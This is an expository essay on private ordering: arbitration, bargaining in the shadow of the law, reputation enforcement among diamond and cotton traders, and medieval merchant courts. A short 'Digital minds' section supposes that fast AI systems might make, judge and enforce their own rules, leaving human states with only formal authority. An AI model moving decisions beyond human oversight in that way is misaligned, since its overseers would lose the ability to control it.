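# Private ordering that bypasses slow state institutions

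## What is private ordering, and why do people leave the state's courts?

Private ordering is the making, applying or enforcing of rules by the people concerned, without relying on the state for some or all of that work. Merchants practise it when they bring a dispute before a panel of other merchants, as do stock exchanges when they discipline their own brokers and online marketplaces when they refund a buyer without asking a judge. Some legal scholars use the term much more broadly. Ware (2019), in *Private Ordering and Commercial Arbitration*, lists writers who apply it to ordinary contracts, customs among Californian ranchers, credit-rating agencies, the body that accredits American hospitals, and the Mafia. Others use it more narrowly. Drahozal, an arbitration scholar, describes a literature about people who enforce contracts without the courts, most often by damaging the reputation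 of whoever cheats.

The term "private ordering" covers both sales contracts and the Mafia, so it is of little use until one asks which of the state's functions private parties are performing.

### Three tasks

States do at least three things with law: they make rules, decide disputes under those rules, and enforce the decisions. Ware credits this division to the American legal scholar Soia Mentschikoff, who worked it out from a survey of trade associations in her 1961 article *Commercial Arbitration*.

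Any of the three can pass into private hands while the others stay public. People who sign a contract or write a will make binding rules for themselves, but a public court still decides what the document means and a sheriff still collects. People who hire an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision (the award) they have agreed in advance to accept, have their dispute decided privately, though the arbitrator may well apply a state's statute. Only the enforcement is private when a lender sues a defaulting borrower in a public court, wins quickly, and then reports the judgment to the credit bureaus instead of sending for the sheriff, because reporting is cheaper and hurts the borrower enough.

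Suppose an American grain dealer sells a mill a load of maize for $10,000. The mill complains that the maize arrived damp and refuses to pay.

If the dealer sues, the rules on delivery and rejection come from the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales that American states have adopted. A public judge decides the case, and if the mill loses and does not pay, a sheriff can seize its property. Even here, some of the terms are private, because the parties set the price and the quality grade themselves.

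The contract might instead send disputes to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which organises arbitration for businesses of every kind. The parties then choose and pay an arbitrator, who generally applies the same state law a court would. If the mill ignores the award, the dealer can ask a court to confirm it, and the sheriff then enforces it. Arbitration of this kind replaces the state's judge but still relies mostly on state law and enforcement.

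Or both firms may belong to the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body that settles disputes between its members without any public official. Members must bring these disputes to the association's arbitrators, who apply its own trade rules. Those rules differ from state law. The Code, for example, imposes a broad duty of good faith, and the association's rules have no explicit equivalent. If a mill refuses to pay, the association reports the mill's conduct in its newsletter and may suspend or expel it, which hurts the mill to the extent that other dealers then refuse its business.

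In practice the three tasks affect one another, and who enforced awards had a lot to do with who made the rules. Mentschikoff noticed that the AAA, which relied on courts to enforce its awards, strongly pressed its arbitrators not to write down their reasons, because an award without reasons gives a judge no error to find. It also tried not to use the same arbitrator more than once or twice a year. Its cases therefore left almost no precedents, and no private body of rules grew out of them. Trade associations had their own sanctions and worried less about judges. They kept the same arbitrators, and some circulated written opinions, so earlier decisions guided later ones.

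A public rulebook also does not guarantee that the arbitrator will follow it. Of the arbitrators Mentschikoff studied, 80% thought they ought to decide within the rules of law, but almost 90% believed they could ignore those rules when doing so would be more just.

### The shadow of the law

People may rely on a court without ever going to one. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) argue that this happens in divorce. Probably fewer than one American divorce in ten involved a dispute that the couple fought out before a judge; the rest settled. But they settled knowing roughly what a judge would have ordered, which gave each side what Mnookin and Kornhauser call bargaining chips. If the law gave every mother custody and every father two weekends a month, no mother would accept less without getting something in return, so a father who wanted more time would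 have to offer money or some other concession. The shadow of the law is this influence of state courts on private bargains and rulings, which lasts as long as either side could still go to court.

Suppose the dealer in the damp maize dispute has an even chance of winning the full $10,000, and a trial would cost each side $2,000. The dealer can expect $5,000 less costs, or $3,000, from going to court. The mill can expect to lose $5,000 plus costs, or $7,000. Any settlement between $3,000 and $7,000 beats a trial for both, if neither minds risk. If the legislature then changes the rule on damp grain so that the dealer's chance rises to 80%, the dealer expects $6,000 and the mill expects to lose $10,000, so the whole range moves up by $3,000. The parties still settle out of court, but the public rule affects how much the mill pays. Costs and delay also affect the settlement, since the side least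 able to wait will accept worse terms.

The law's effect on private bargaining is harder to predict when the law itself is uncertain. Custody law mostly required judges to follow the "best interests of the child", a standard that allowed almost any outcome. Mnookin and Kornhauser observe that such a vague standard affects cautious parents differently from those willing to take risks, and they admit that no theory of bargaining could predict the outcomes with confidence. Later work has been even more cautious about how much the law influences private negotiation. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a small interview study of recently divorced men and women, treats that influence as an open question and looks for it in how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they ask for information.

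Some private orders appear not to depend on the courts at all. Robert Ellickson, a law professor, studied cattle trespass in Shasta County, California, and found that neighbours applied their own norms instead of the county's law, enforcing them through gossip and occasionally threats to kill the trespassing animal. Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, insists on distinguishing these cases from arbitration. An arbitrator's award has force because a court will enforce it, whereas the ranchers' norms had force without a court and differed from the rule a court would have applied. He argues that scholars who group the two together misunderstand why either exists.

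### Is it law without a state?

People have long disagreed about whether the ranchers' norms or the grain association's rules count as law. Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for the state, arguing that people without a government cannot keep the peace among themselves. Critics use the term legal centralism for the view that law belongs to the state alone. Their own position, legal pluralism, starts from the observation that people often live under several orders at once. *Legal Pluralism*, a survey of the field, points to factories, corporations and universities with written codes, tribunals and security forces. *Privatizing Personalized Law* (2019) notes that diamond dealers and sports leagues also draft rules, judge cases and punish offenders themselves.

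A centralist can answer that a university expels students only because the state allows it to, and that the state would intervene if the university began to imprison them. The pluralist replies that states also tolerate a good deal that they could not stop. Part of the disagreement is verbal. *Legal Pluralism and Analytical Jurisprudence* argues that pluralists wrongly attribute to mainstream philosophers of law a view that equates law with the state, and confuse the question of what law is with the question of who in fact keeps order. Even *Against Legal Pluralism* grants that the move away from the state-centred view brought very considerable gains.

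The quarrel also involves a factual claim. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast hold that private ordering, not the institutions of government, produces and sustains the rule of law. A reviewer at Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, calls the claim provocative. It would be hard to test by arguing over the word "law". Asking who makes the rules, who decides and who enforces is more useful, because one can answer those questions without settling the philosophical dispute.

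### Reasons for leaving

People complain most readily about delay. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* estimated how long a seller would need, from filing suit to collecting the money, to recover payment through the courts from a buyer who rejected a delivery as faulty. The estimates were 164 days in Singapore, 1,120 in Italy and 1,445, or almost four years, in India. They are for one standard case, not averages of real ones, and the Bank ended the series in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for some other countries. Still, the gap between Singapore and India is too wide to be a product of the method alone.

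Cost is another reason people avoid the courts. Litigation requires lawyers and long procedures, and its outcome is hard to predict and may be all or nothing. Enforcing a judgment adds further expense. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe how divorced parents avoid the expense of enforcement. A father who owes $25,000 in child support may prefer monthly instalments to a single payment, because he can withhold them if the mother blocks his visits. She can make visits difficult if he stops paying. Most courts recognised neither form of retaliation, but both were quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit.

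Merchants also want judges who know the trade. For example, someone who handles maize can judge whether it is too damp to mill. Mentschikoff found that trade associations mostly forbade or discouraged lawyers in their hearings. At the American Arbitration Association, by contrast, lawyers represented at least one party in 80% of cases. Others want privacy. Leading members of New York's Jewish community in the 1920s preferred to settle immigrants' disputes internally, partly because a public trial might embarrass the whole community.

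Sometimes no single public court has the necessary reach. A buyer and seller in different countries each fear the other's judges, language and procedure, and a judgment from home may be worthless where the other side keeps its assets. Mentschikoff's survey, with 547 relevant responses, fits this explanation well. Organised arbitration was more common in associations that traded abroad, in those whose members bought for resale, and in those that dealt in raw goods. Close to 100% of the associations with all three characteristics had arbitration machinery.

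Finally, some groups reject the state or have reason to hide from it. The founders of the Israeli kibbutzim, the collective farms, regarded law as a bourgeois instrument of control. The Mafia forbids its members to talk to the police, and it cannot realistically sue to collect a drug debt.

Slow courts explain less of the move to private ordering than the complaints suggest. Singapore has the fastest courts of the three countries above but is also one of the world's busiest seats of international arbitration, which makes little sense if people arbitrate mainly to escape slow judges. Ware cites the arbitration lawyer Laurence Craig, who thought that speed, informality and economy had some influence on international arbitration, but that the "essential driving force" was the wish to stay out of a foreign court.

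Richman reaches a similar view of the trade associations by a different argument. He concludes that they set up private systems to save on the cost of enforcement, whereas the usual account is that merchants wanted cheaper and quicker judges. Merchants who wanted only that could have used ordinary arbitration and left collection to the sheriff, but the associations built their own sanctions. His argument is strongest for trades in which a court order comes too late to be useful, and it leaves room for expertise as a second motive.

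Many businesses stay in the state's courts. Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller looked for arbitration clauses in the contracts of publicly held American companies and found surprisingly few, which they took as a sign that sophisticated firms may prefer litigation. Ware and a co-author objected that the sample seemed to contain no contracts for the sale of goods, where arbitration has always been most common. Their criticism is fair, but it also implies that the preference for arbitration varies greatly between kinds of deals.

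### When the state shows people the door

The parties described so far left the state's courts by choice, but some critics argue that states often create private orders on purpose or push people into them.

Officials sometimes steer people away from the state's courts. In Shasta County, a 1945 California statute let the elected supervisors, whom established ranchers could pressure, decide where cattle owners would be liable for trespass. When smallholders called to complain about stray cattle, the county's animal control officer told them about the ranchers' grazing rights and not about their own remedies. In New York, two Jewish lawyers founded a Jewish Court of Arbitration in 1920, and the civil courts and welfare agencies sent people to it. After one man slapped another at a cantors' concert, a night-court magistrate learned that they were Jewish and referred them there without hearing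 the details.

The clearest evidence concerns American consumers and employees. According to *Diffusing Disputes* (2015), the duty to arbitrate rested on consent from 1925, when the Federal Arbitration Act was passed, until the mid-1980s. The US Supreme Court then began enforcing waivers of court and of class actions that companies required of people buying goods or applying for jobs. Richman adds that the Court did so even against state laws meant to protect consumers' access to court. Someone who clicked through a phone contract has hardly chosen to leave the courts.

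Judges have a motive to accept private settlements, which lighten their load. Mnookin and Kornhauser cite a Connecticut study in which hearings in uncontested divorces averaged four minutes, and an English study in which courts changed the child's residence in 0.6% of uncontested cases.

The criticism applies less to merchants. Ware counts trade association arbitration as private ordering that governments neither help nor oppose much, and observant Jewish traders, including diamond dealers, avoided outside courts long before New York had an arbitration statute. State encouragement explains most consumer arbitration but little of the arbitration among diamond dealers. The critics' second point holds for both kinds of arbitration. A group's leaders often make the decision to stay out of court, and a poorer member who depends on them for work or credit may have no real choice.

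### Digital minds

The same reasons for leaving would apply to digital minds, though their relative importance would differ. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers, such as an AI system or an emulation of a human brain, whether or not it is conscious. Its subjective speed is how much time it experiences per unit of calendar time, with a normal human at 1. At a subjective speed of 1,000, Singapore's 164 days would last about 450 years for the mind. Such minds might then write rules, judge disputes and punish cheating among themselves. Human-run states could keep formal authority over them (the recognised legal right to decide) but lose effective authority (actual control over what is decided and done). Whether that would happen depends partly on speed and partly on the less obvious reasons for leaving, above all whether the minds could enforce their own judgments or would still need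 state officials to do it.

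## How can a group enforce its own rules without police?

A group without police can punish a cheat as the grain association does, by telling other traders, who then refuse to deal with the cheat. This reputation mechanism works only if the lost income exceeds the gain from cheating, and a short calculation shows when it does.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a group of traders deal with one another once a year. A member in good standing earns b more each year than they could from their next-best alternative. A member who keeps goods without paying for them gains g once. The others detect this with probability p and, if they do, exclude the cheat permanently. A dollar expected next year is worth d dollars today, so someone with a d of 0.9 would accept 90 cents now instead.

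An excluded member loses b next year, which is worth d × b today. The same loss a year later is worth d² × b, and so on. All the future losses add up to d × b / (1 − d). Since the group catches a cheat only with probability p, honesty pays if

g ≤ p × d × b / (1 − d)

A member who cheats undetected faces the same choice again the next year, so if cheating once is not worthwhile, cheating repeatedly is not worthwhile either.

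If membership brings a benefit (b) of 10 per period and the discount factor (d) is 0.9, future membership is worth 90. If the group catches and expels every cheat, a member has no reason to cheat for a gain of 90 or less. If it catches only half of them, that limit falls to 45.

The value of d depends on patience and on the chance of another round. A trader who values next year's dollar at 95 cents and has a 95% chance of still being in business has a d of about 0.9. Small changes in d have a large effect on the limit, which rises to 190 if d is 0.95 and falls to 40 if d is 0.8.

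The value of b depends on what an excluded trader can earn elsewhere. If a rival market opens where the trader could still earn 8 of the 10, b falls to 2 and the limit drops from 90 to 18.

Group size affects both b and p. Suppose a trader deals equally with 20 partners and cheats one of them. If only the victim stops trading with the cheat, the cheat loses a twentieth of b and the limit is 4.5. If all 20 stop, the limit is 90, but the other 19 must first hear of the fraud and then act on it. If the victim discovers the fraud nine times in ten, the news reaches a given trader eight times in ten, and that trader acts on it seven times in ten, p is only about 0.5.

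Richman (2006) writes in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* that for this to work, a group needs accurate information that spreads widely and punishment that members carry out together. Accuracy matters because false accusations weaken the reward for honesty. If the group catches every cheat but also wrongly excludes one honest member in twenty each year, the limit in the example falls from 90 to about 59.

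Joint punishment, in which every member refuses to deal with a cheat, is harder to explain because the cheat can offer a good price to anyone willing to ignore the ban. Richman gives two reasons why diamond merchants mostly decline such offers. Merchants judge one another by whom they deal with, so trading with a known cheat damages a merchant's own reputation. A cheat also has less future business to lose, so he is more likely to cheat again.

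### The diamond dealers of New York

The best-known modern example is the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes using the Club's bylaws and interviews with dealers. The Club then had about 2,000 members, who handled around 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Dealers need credit because a stone takes weeks to cut and sell. A seller commonly hands over the stone and waits 30 or 60 days for payment, with little security beyond the buyer's word.

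The Club's trade rules make an oral deal binding once the parties say "mazel u'broche", a wish for luck and blessing. A buyer can also make an offer by sealing the stone in an envelope, writing the terms on it and signing across the seal. The offer then binds the buyer until one o'clock the next day. A buyer who regretted the offer might avoid the telephone until the deadline, so the rules let the seller write an acceptance on the wrapper and have a Club director certify the time. Bernstein argues that this kind of evasion is too hard to check for reputation to prevent it. In the terms used above, p is low, and the Club compensates with a written, certified record.

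Members promise to bring their disputes to the Club. A member who sues instead faces a fine or expulsion, and the court will not hear the case. A Floor Committee handles plain refusals to pay and can bar a member from the trading hall for up to 20 days. If the facts are in doubt, the parties must first try conciliation before a panel of three. If that fails, the case goes to the Board of Arbitrators, whose members are dealers elected for two years. They must decide within ten days of the hearing. The loser has ten days to appeal to five new arbitrators, but must pay three times the original fee and deposit security for the whole award.

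The arbitrators do not apply New York contract law. They rely on trade custom, some common sense and some Jewish law, and they give no written reasons. They can also award damages greater than the loss. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it. The board ordered him to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. Dealers complained that the arbitrators were hard to predict and tended to split the difference, which encouraged the parties to settle. Of about 150 complaints a year, only 30 to 40 ended in a judgment.

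If the loser of an arbitration pays promptly, the matter stays secret. After ten working days without payment, the Club posts the loser's name and photograph in its rooms and informs the other diamond exchanges, or bourses, in a world federation that then had twenty. Each bourse has agreed to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allows. The arbitrators can also suspend or expel the debtor, but they prefer suspension because an expelled member has nothing left to lose and may sue. Bankrupt members must arrange to repay all their debts to the trade, including any that a public bankruptcy court has forgiven. Those who do may be readmitted, so good standing keeps some value even for a ruined dealer.

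Slow courts better explain why the diamond trade's private system survived than how it began. Bernstein reports that a New York lawsuit could take up to three years, and a dealer without spare cash might have to stop trading in the meantime. The interest a court adds to its judgment would not cover that loss. But she also writes that the trade's customs arose for reasons unrelated to defects in the courts. Jewish law already discouraged lawsuits between Jews before outside judges, and dealers valued secrecy.

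State courts still had some power over the dealers. A winner could ask a court to confirm an award, though few needed to, because losers did not want a court case to make their debts public. Judges could also intervene when the procedure was unfair. In 1984 a New York appeals court sent a case to an independent arbitrator after a letter accusing the plaintiff of sympathy for the Palestine Liberation Organization circulated at the Club.

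Martin Rapaport's case tested the limits of the Club's power. He published a list of diamond prices that other dealers resented. In the early 1980s the Club expelled him, officially for telling the press that dealers would sell to the devil, and asked a Jewish court to ban him from the community. Rapaport went to court, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the Club, which it later dropped. The Club readmitted him on undisclosed terms, and he eventually became one of its arbitrators. Bernstein points out that Rapaport had always paid his debts, so other traders had no commercial reason to avoid him. Expulsion hurt a member only when it gave other traders information they wanted. After the case, the Club expelled members only once a court had affirmed the award against them.

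Bernstein concludes that the group enforces its rules mainly through reputation, and that arbitration mostly supports this. Dealers told her that they offered members and non-members the same terms, and non-members rarely sued each other either. But this is the dealers' own account, and some of their behaviour suggests that arbitration matters more than that. For example, traders gave the lack of arbitration as one reason for leaving a new club in Los Angeles.

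### Cotton merchants and their mills

American cotton merchants and textile mills have run a similar system since the mid-1800s without the religious ties. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) found that most of their contracts follow private trade rules and send disputes to private tribunals. The Board of Appeals settles disputes between merchants and mills. Its two arbitrators, one chosen by each side's trade association, decide from documents alone, with the parties' names removed. A member pays $400 to file a case and gets the money back if it wins. The Memphis Cotton Exchange, whose 90 member firms handled about three-quarters of the American cotton trade, holds hearings before seven arbitrators. Claims must reach it within 30 days, and it may expel a member who rejects an award.

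Bernstein describes these tribunals as quick and cheap, and says merchants comply with awards promptly. The Board of Appeals heard 28 cases between 1975 and 1996, little more than one a year, and its two arbitrators never needed a third to break a tie. This small caseload fits her account of a cooperative trade, but it would also fit a trade in which firms accept their losses rather than pursue disputes.

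The cotton tribunals write opinions, and the Board of Appeals sends its own to all members of both associations without the parties' names. Members sometimes wanted the names. In 1967 the chairman of a very large cotton company wrote to ask which seller had refused to be bound by an award after a crop failure. Anonymity was meant to protect the parties, but it also kept other traders from learning what they most needed to know, which was who had refused to accept an award.

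Private rules were not always quicker to change than public ones. An official of the merchants' association complained in 1952 that amending the trade rules took at least a couple of years, because merchants and mills both had to agree. The industry also still relied on the state for some help. In 1972 it arranged for cotton examiners at the US Department of Agriculture to judge disputes over quality.

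### Family and religion

In *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, Barak Richman (2002) doubts that the prospect of future business could keep diamond dealers honest. He argues that stealing a packet of diamonds brings in more than a career of honest trading. Diamonds are easy to hide, and a thief can sell them abroad. Brokers, who carry other people's stones, may earn only 1% or 2% of a sale. Suppose a broker makes $50,000 a year more than in any other job. With a discount factor (d) of 0.9 and certain detection, the fear of losing that extra income would deter thefts only up to $450,000, and a single packet could be worth more.

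His later article gives separate answers for two kinds of people in the trade. Dealers mostly belong to family firms. An older relative introduces a young dealer and promises to cover any losses, and the young dealer inherits the family's reputation along with the business. This removes the temptation to cheat just before retirement, because doing so would ruin several descendants.

The honesty of the brokers and cutters is harder to explain. Many are ultra-Orthodox Jews who earn little and hope their sons will study religion instead of entering the trade. Richman attributes their honesty to what their community can withhold, such as a part in daily prayers, a place at a good school or a respectable marriage for their children. A thief would lose all of this and could not buy it back. In the condition above, community life adds a large amount to b.

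Bernstein also mentions these ties, but she treats them as support for commercial reputation and thought the system had stayed strong as religious discipline weakened. Richman considers them essential, citing the rise of Indian merchants, who by 2006 handled about two-thirds of Antwerp's diamond trade. Most came from one small religious community, the Jains of Palanpur, and relied on relatives posted abroad. This is good evidence that close families and communities have an advantage in the trade, and that the mechanism is not unique to Jews. It does not show whether family firms alone would be enough.

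Early Israel fits Richman's account least well, because refugees without family connections entered the diamond trade there in large numbers. He suggests that they had little chance to flee or hide in a small country, and that the Holocaust may have created unusual solidarity. If he is right about the first point, the difficulty of leaving made traders follow the rules, as family ties did elsewhere.

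### Close-knit neighbours

The Shasta County ranchers had even less formal structure, with no written code, tribunal or organised boycott. Richman describes each rancher as reacting individually to gossip, with the separate reactions adding up to a real penalty. Ellickson attributed their success to being close-knit, meaning that most members had some way to punish one another and news of how people behaved travelled easily. Neighbours who expect to share a fence for decades also have a high d, and moving a ranch is difficult.

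In a 1989 article on whaling, which Bernstein quotes, Ellickson proposed that such groups "tend to develop for the ordinary run of problems norms that are wealth maximizing". Whalers often disputed who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had killed, and they reduced these disputes with rules suited to each species. For right whales, which were slow, a ship generally kept its claim only while its line held the whale. Sperm whales fought and dived, often breaking the line, so the first ship to harpoon one could keep its claim as long as it stayed in fresh pursuit.

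The prediction covers only the group's own wealth and its everyday problems. Whalers' customs did nothing to stop them from hunting whales towards extinction. The prediction is also hard to test, since a scholar who finds a lasting custom can usually think of some way it saves money. Bernstein similarly infers from the long survival of diamond customs under many different legal systems that they are probably efficient for insiders, but habit or the difficulty of entering the trade could also have preserved them. In Shasta County, established ranchers' influence over the county's supervisors also raises doubt about whether power was spread evenly enough for the prediction to apply.

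### The Maghribi traders

In a 1989 article, *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, the economic historian Avner Greif described the same mechanism among the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. Many of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue's store of discarded papers. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif argued that the traders hired agents from among themselves, shared news of misconduct by letter, and together refused to employ anyone who had cheated one of them. In one of his cases, merchants accused an agent in Jerusalem of embezzlement, and traders as far away as Sicily refused to deal with him until he compensated the victim.

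Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reexamined the evidence on the Maghribi traders in a 2012 article, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They accepted that the traders cared about reputation but found little support for a closed coalition that punished collectively. They argued that Maghribis also did business with outsiders and used courts alongside informal pressure, much as other medieval merchants did. Greif replied the same year, in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?*, that many of the legal cases they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade and that courts played only a marginal part in controlling agents abroad.

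Counting lawsuits cannot fully show whether merchants could enforce their rules without courts. Traders may have avoided court because exclusion was enough, or because they settled based on what they expected a court to decide. The letters are good evidence that merchants used the threat of lost business, but much weaker evidence that the threat would have worked without courts.

### Where the mechanism fails

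Gossip spreads less easily in large groups than it did in Shasta County, but members can buy some of the information they lack. Seafax, an American company, compiles fish buyers' payment histories so that wholesalers can check on strangers. In the early 1990s, the diamond bourses were considering a shared database of judgments and a rule requiring each bourse to own a fax machine. Judges at the medieval Champagne fairs may have spread similar information among merchants from distant towns. Size matters less where firms know many of the same firms. Bernstein (2016), in *Beyond Relational Contracts*, credits a dense network of this kind with letting Midwestern manufacturers and their suppliers make little use of the law.

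Expulsion is a weaker threat when members are anonymous, because a cheat can return under a new name. If a new identity costs 5, the threat of expulsion won't deter cheating that gains more than 5, even when membership is worth 90. Groups therefore make newcomers wait or pay. The New York Club required two years in the industry, posted each applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object, and kept new members on probation for two years. Such requirements also keep out some honest people. A group can instead ask for a deposit, or bond, that members lose if they cheat.

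The threat of losing future business fails if members know which round of trading will be the last, because every member then has a reason to cheat in that round. Good standing in the last round is therefore worth nothing, so members have no reason to be honest in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Real groups avoid this mostly because members do not know which round will be the last. A slump can make some members suspect that the last round has come, and can leave others unable to pay. When diamond prices fell after 1980, dealers defaulted on their loans and left Israeli banks holding stones worth $1.5 billion.

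Finally, some gains from cheating are too large to deter. If the limit is 90, a seller can safely send goods worth 50 but not goods worth 200. The seller could safely send four shipments of 50, waiting for payment after each, but this takes longer. Diamond dealers usually sell the largest stones at public auction, partly to get a reliable price and partly, according to Bernstein, to reduce the chance that a buyer will default.

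## Did medieval merchants run their own legal system?

Writers on private ordering often cite the medieval *lex mercatoria*, or law merchant, as their largest example. They claim that traders across Europe, far more numerous and scattered than the Maghribis or New York's diamond dealers, had their own commercial law. The legal scholars Harold Berman and Leon Trakman made this claim in books published in 1983, and the economist Bruce Benson developed it from 1989.

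Defenders of the law merchant thesis say that when long-distance trade revived in the eleventh century, merchants found the existing courts slow, formal and parochial. A judge might refuse to enforce a loan with interest or to accept account books as evidence, and had no power over a debtor who had gone home. In this account, merchants therefore settled on common customs, judged one another's disputes and shunned anyone who ignored a ruling. *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs 2002) disputes the thesis but quotes Benson's summary of it, that merchants' law was "voluntarily produced, voluntarily adjudicated, and voluntarily enforced". If Benson is right, private parties across Europe did the state's work of making, applying and enforcing law.

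### A judge who keeps records

Ostracism is easy to explain among 2,000 diamond dealers who can see a debtor's photograph on the wall. But a Florentine buying cloth at a French fair could hardly know how a merchant from Ypres had treated other strangers the year before. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models mathematically how a judge without police could solve this problem.

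Milgrom and colleagues treat each deal as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were honest than if both cheated. Suppose an honest deal earns each trader 100. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 700, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, which amounts to not trading, both get nothing. Milgrom and colleagues assume that no two traders ever meet twice and that nobody learns how others have behaved. They prove that under those conditions everyone cheats every time.

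Adding a judge changes the result. Each deal now has six steps:

1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim of cheating may complain to the judge, at some cost, but only after paying the fee in step 1.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force payment.
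6. The judge permanently records any refusal.

Traders with clean records pay the fee, deal honestly with each other, and refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. A cheat who refuses to pay a judgment therefore loses all future trade, even though he will never meet his victim again.

The arithmetic is that of any reputation mechanism, with the judge's fee and the damages added. Measure everything in units of the profit from one honest deal. Let Q be the fee, a the profit from cheating, F what it costs a cheat to pay the damages, and d, as before, the discount factor. Honest trade can continue if

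(1 − Q) × d / (1 − d) ≥ F ≥ a − 1

Damages must be at least as large as the extra profit from cheating, or cheating will be profitable. They must also be less than the value of staying in good standing, or the cheat will refuse to pay. Finally, they must cover the victim's cost of complaining, or the judge will never hear of the fraud.

In one of the paper's examples, the system only just deters cheating. Cheating earns 700 instead of 100, the fee takes a third of an honest profit, and a complaint costs 300. Half of what a cheat pays in damages is lost in the transfer, as might happen if he had to sell land quickly. Good standing is worth 600 if d, the weight traders put on the next period's profit relative to this one's, is 0.9. Damages that cost the cheat 600 cancel the extra profit, and the 300 that reaches the victim just covers the complaint. If d fell to 0.8, good standing would be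 worth only 267, and a cheat would refuse to pay any damages large enough to deter cheating.

In Milgrom and colleagues' model, only traders who have paid the judge's fee for checking a partner's record can bring a complaint against that partner. This discourages traders from skipping the fee and relying on others to check, because a partner who knows that a trader has not paid, and so has no remedy, will cheat. The fees also give the judge an income when there are no disputes. While the system works, nobody cheats, so there are no complaints or damages and the fee is the only running cost.

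The judge may be dishonest too. In an extension of the model, the judge threatens to invent an unpaid judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. A trader who expects that paying once will lead to more demands will give up the deal instead, and the judge loses the fee. Milgrom and colleagues did not solve what they thought was the hardest case, in which a trader with a real unpaid judgment bribes the judge to hide it.

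Milgrom, North and Weingast prove that a system of private judges could sustain trade among strangers without police, but not that one existed. Their game also has an outcome in which nobody consults the judge and everyone cheats, and only historical evidence could show which outcome a real fair resembled. They call the model a "stylization" that belongs to no particular place or date, and they accept that the judge might have been a local official. They also concede that merchants at the Champagne fairs, their main inspiration, did not have to consult a judge before each deal, but they argue that control over who could enter the fair had the same effect.

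The model also does not depend on who wrote the rules. A count's judge who applied the count's law and kept a list of unpaid judgments would fit it as well as a merchant would.

### The count's officials at Champagne

The Champagne fairs were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. They rotated among four towns in north-eastern France, and with six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, the market was almost continuous. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, who also challenged Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, looked for private judges at the fairs and found none (*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, 2011).

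The counts of Champagne appointed the fair-wardens, whom Milgrom and colleagues had taken for private judges. The first mention of the wardens dates from 1174. By the 1220s they held court throughout each fair and registered contracts, and by the 1260s they could fine and jail debtors and confiscate their goods. The counts' ordinary courts also heard merchants' cases, as did town and church courts, which held their powers at the fairs under the counts' charters. Litigants could appeal. In 1310 a merchant whom the wardens had ordered to pay a debt appealed to the high court at Troyes, lost, and appealed again to the royal court in Paris.

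Milgrom and colleagues thought that states took over enforcement later, as trade grew, because an official who can seize a debtor's goods saves everyone else the expense of checking records. But officials at Champagne were already seizing goods when the fairs were at their height.

The counts had good reason to help because the fairs brought them a large income. In 1148 a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to the fair at Provins. Count Thibault II wrote to the regent of France to demand compensation, complaining that such attacks would ruin "my fairs". Later counts negotiated treaties with neighbouring princes to protect travellers.

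The private account is more plausible for debtors who had left Champagne, because the wardens could not arrest anyone outside it. After about 1260 the wardens wrote to the authorities where the debtor lived and asked them to collect. If at least three letters failed, the wardens could threaten to ban every merchant under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they threatened London's merchants with a ban because the mayor had decided that a Florentine there did not owe the 1,600 livres a creditor claimed.

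This was a slow way to collect money. London's authorities put the wardens off for seven years in one case, and Florence's for four years in another. In 1264 merchants from Cahors attended the fairs despite a ban.

Edwards and Ogilvie found no ban for an ordinary trading debt before 1260, when the fairs had already flourished for about eighty years. They suggest that debtors paid because anyone who absconded would have lost access to the best market in Europe permanently. This is essentially the calculation in the model, except that the count's officials, not other merchants, kept the debtor away. The evidence from Champagne is therefore strong against private judges but much weaker against the idea that the prospect of future trade kept merchants honest.

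Greif proposed a different private mechanism, in which whole communities answered for their members' debts. In his account, the fair authorities gave up their legal rights over visiting merchants, who were subject to their own community's law and its representative, the consul. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the charter of 1245 did nearly the opposite, freeing some Italian and Provençal merchants from the wardens but placing them directly under the count. Italian and Provençal consuls appear in the records from about that time, and some of them judged disputes within their groups. This is the best evidence from Champagne of merchants judging one another. But the consuls could not decide cases between merchants of different groups, such as a Sienese and a Fleming, and the Flemish merchants, who supplied much of the cloth, never had consuls with such powers.

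The Champagne fairs declined after the French crown took over the region in 1285. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and confiscated their goods. Taxes from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 around 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that the fairs rose and fell with the policies of their rulers. War and confiscation would have ruined a private system too, so the decline is weaker evidence than the court records about who judged disputes.

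### The abbot's court at St Ives

English fairs had their own courts, and the fullest early records come from the one at St Ives in Huntingdonshire. Sachs studied its fourteen surviving rolls, from 1270 to 1324, for a Harvard undergraduate thesis, which he later revised as a law review article. He examined separately who made the rules, who judged cases and who enforced decisions.

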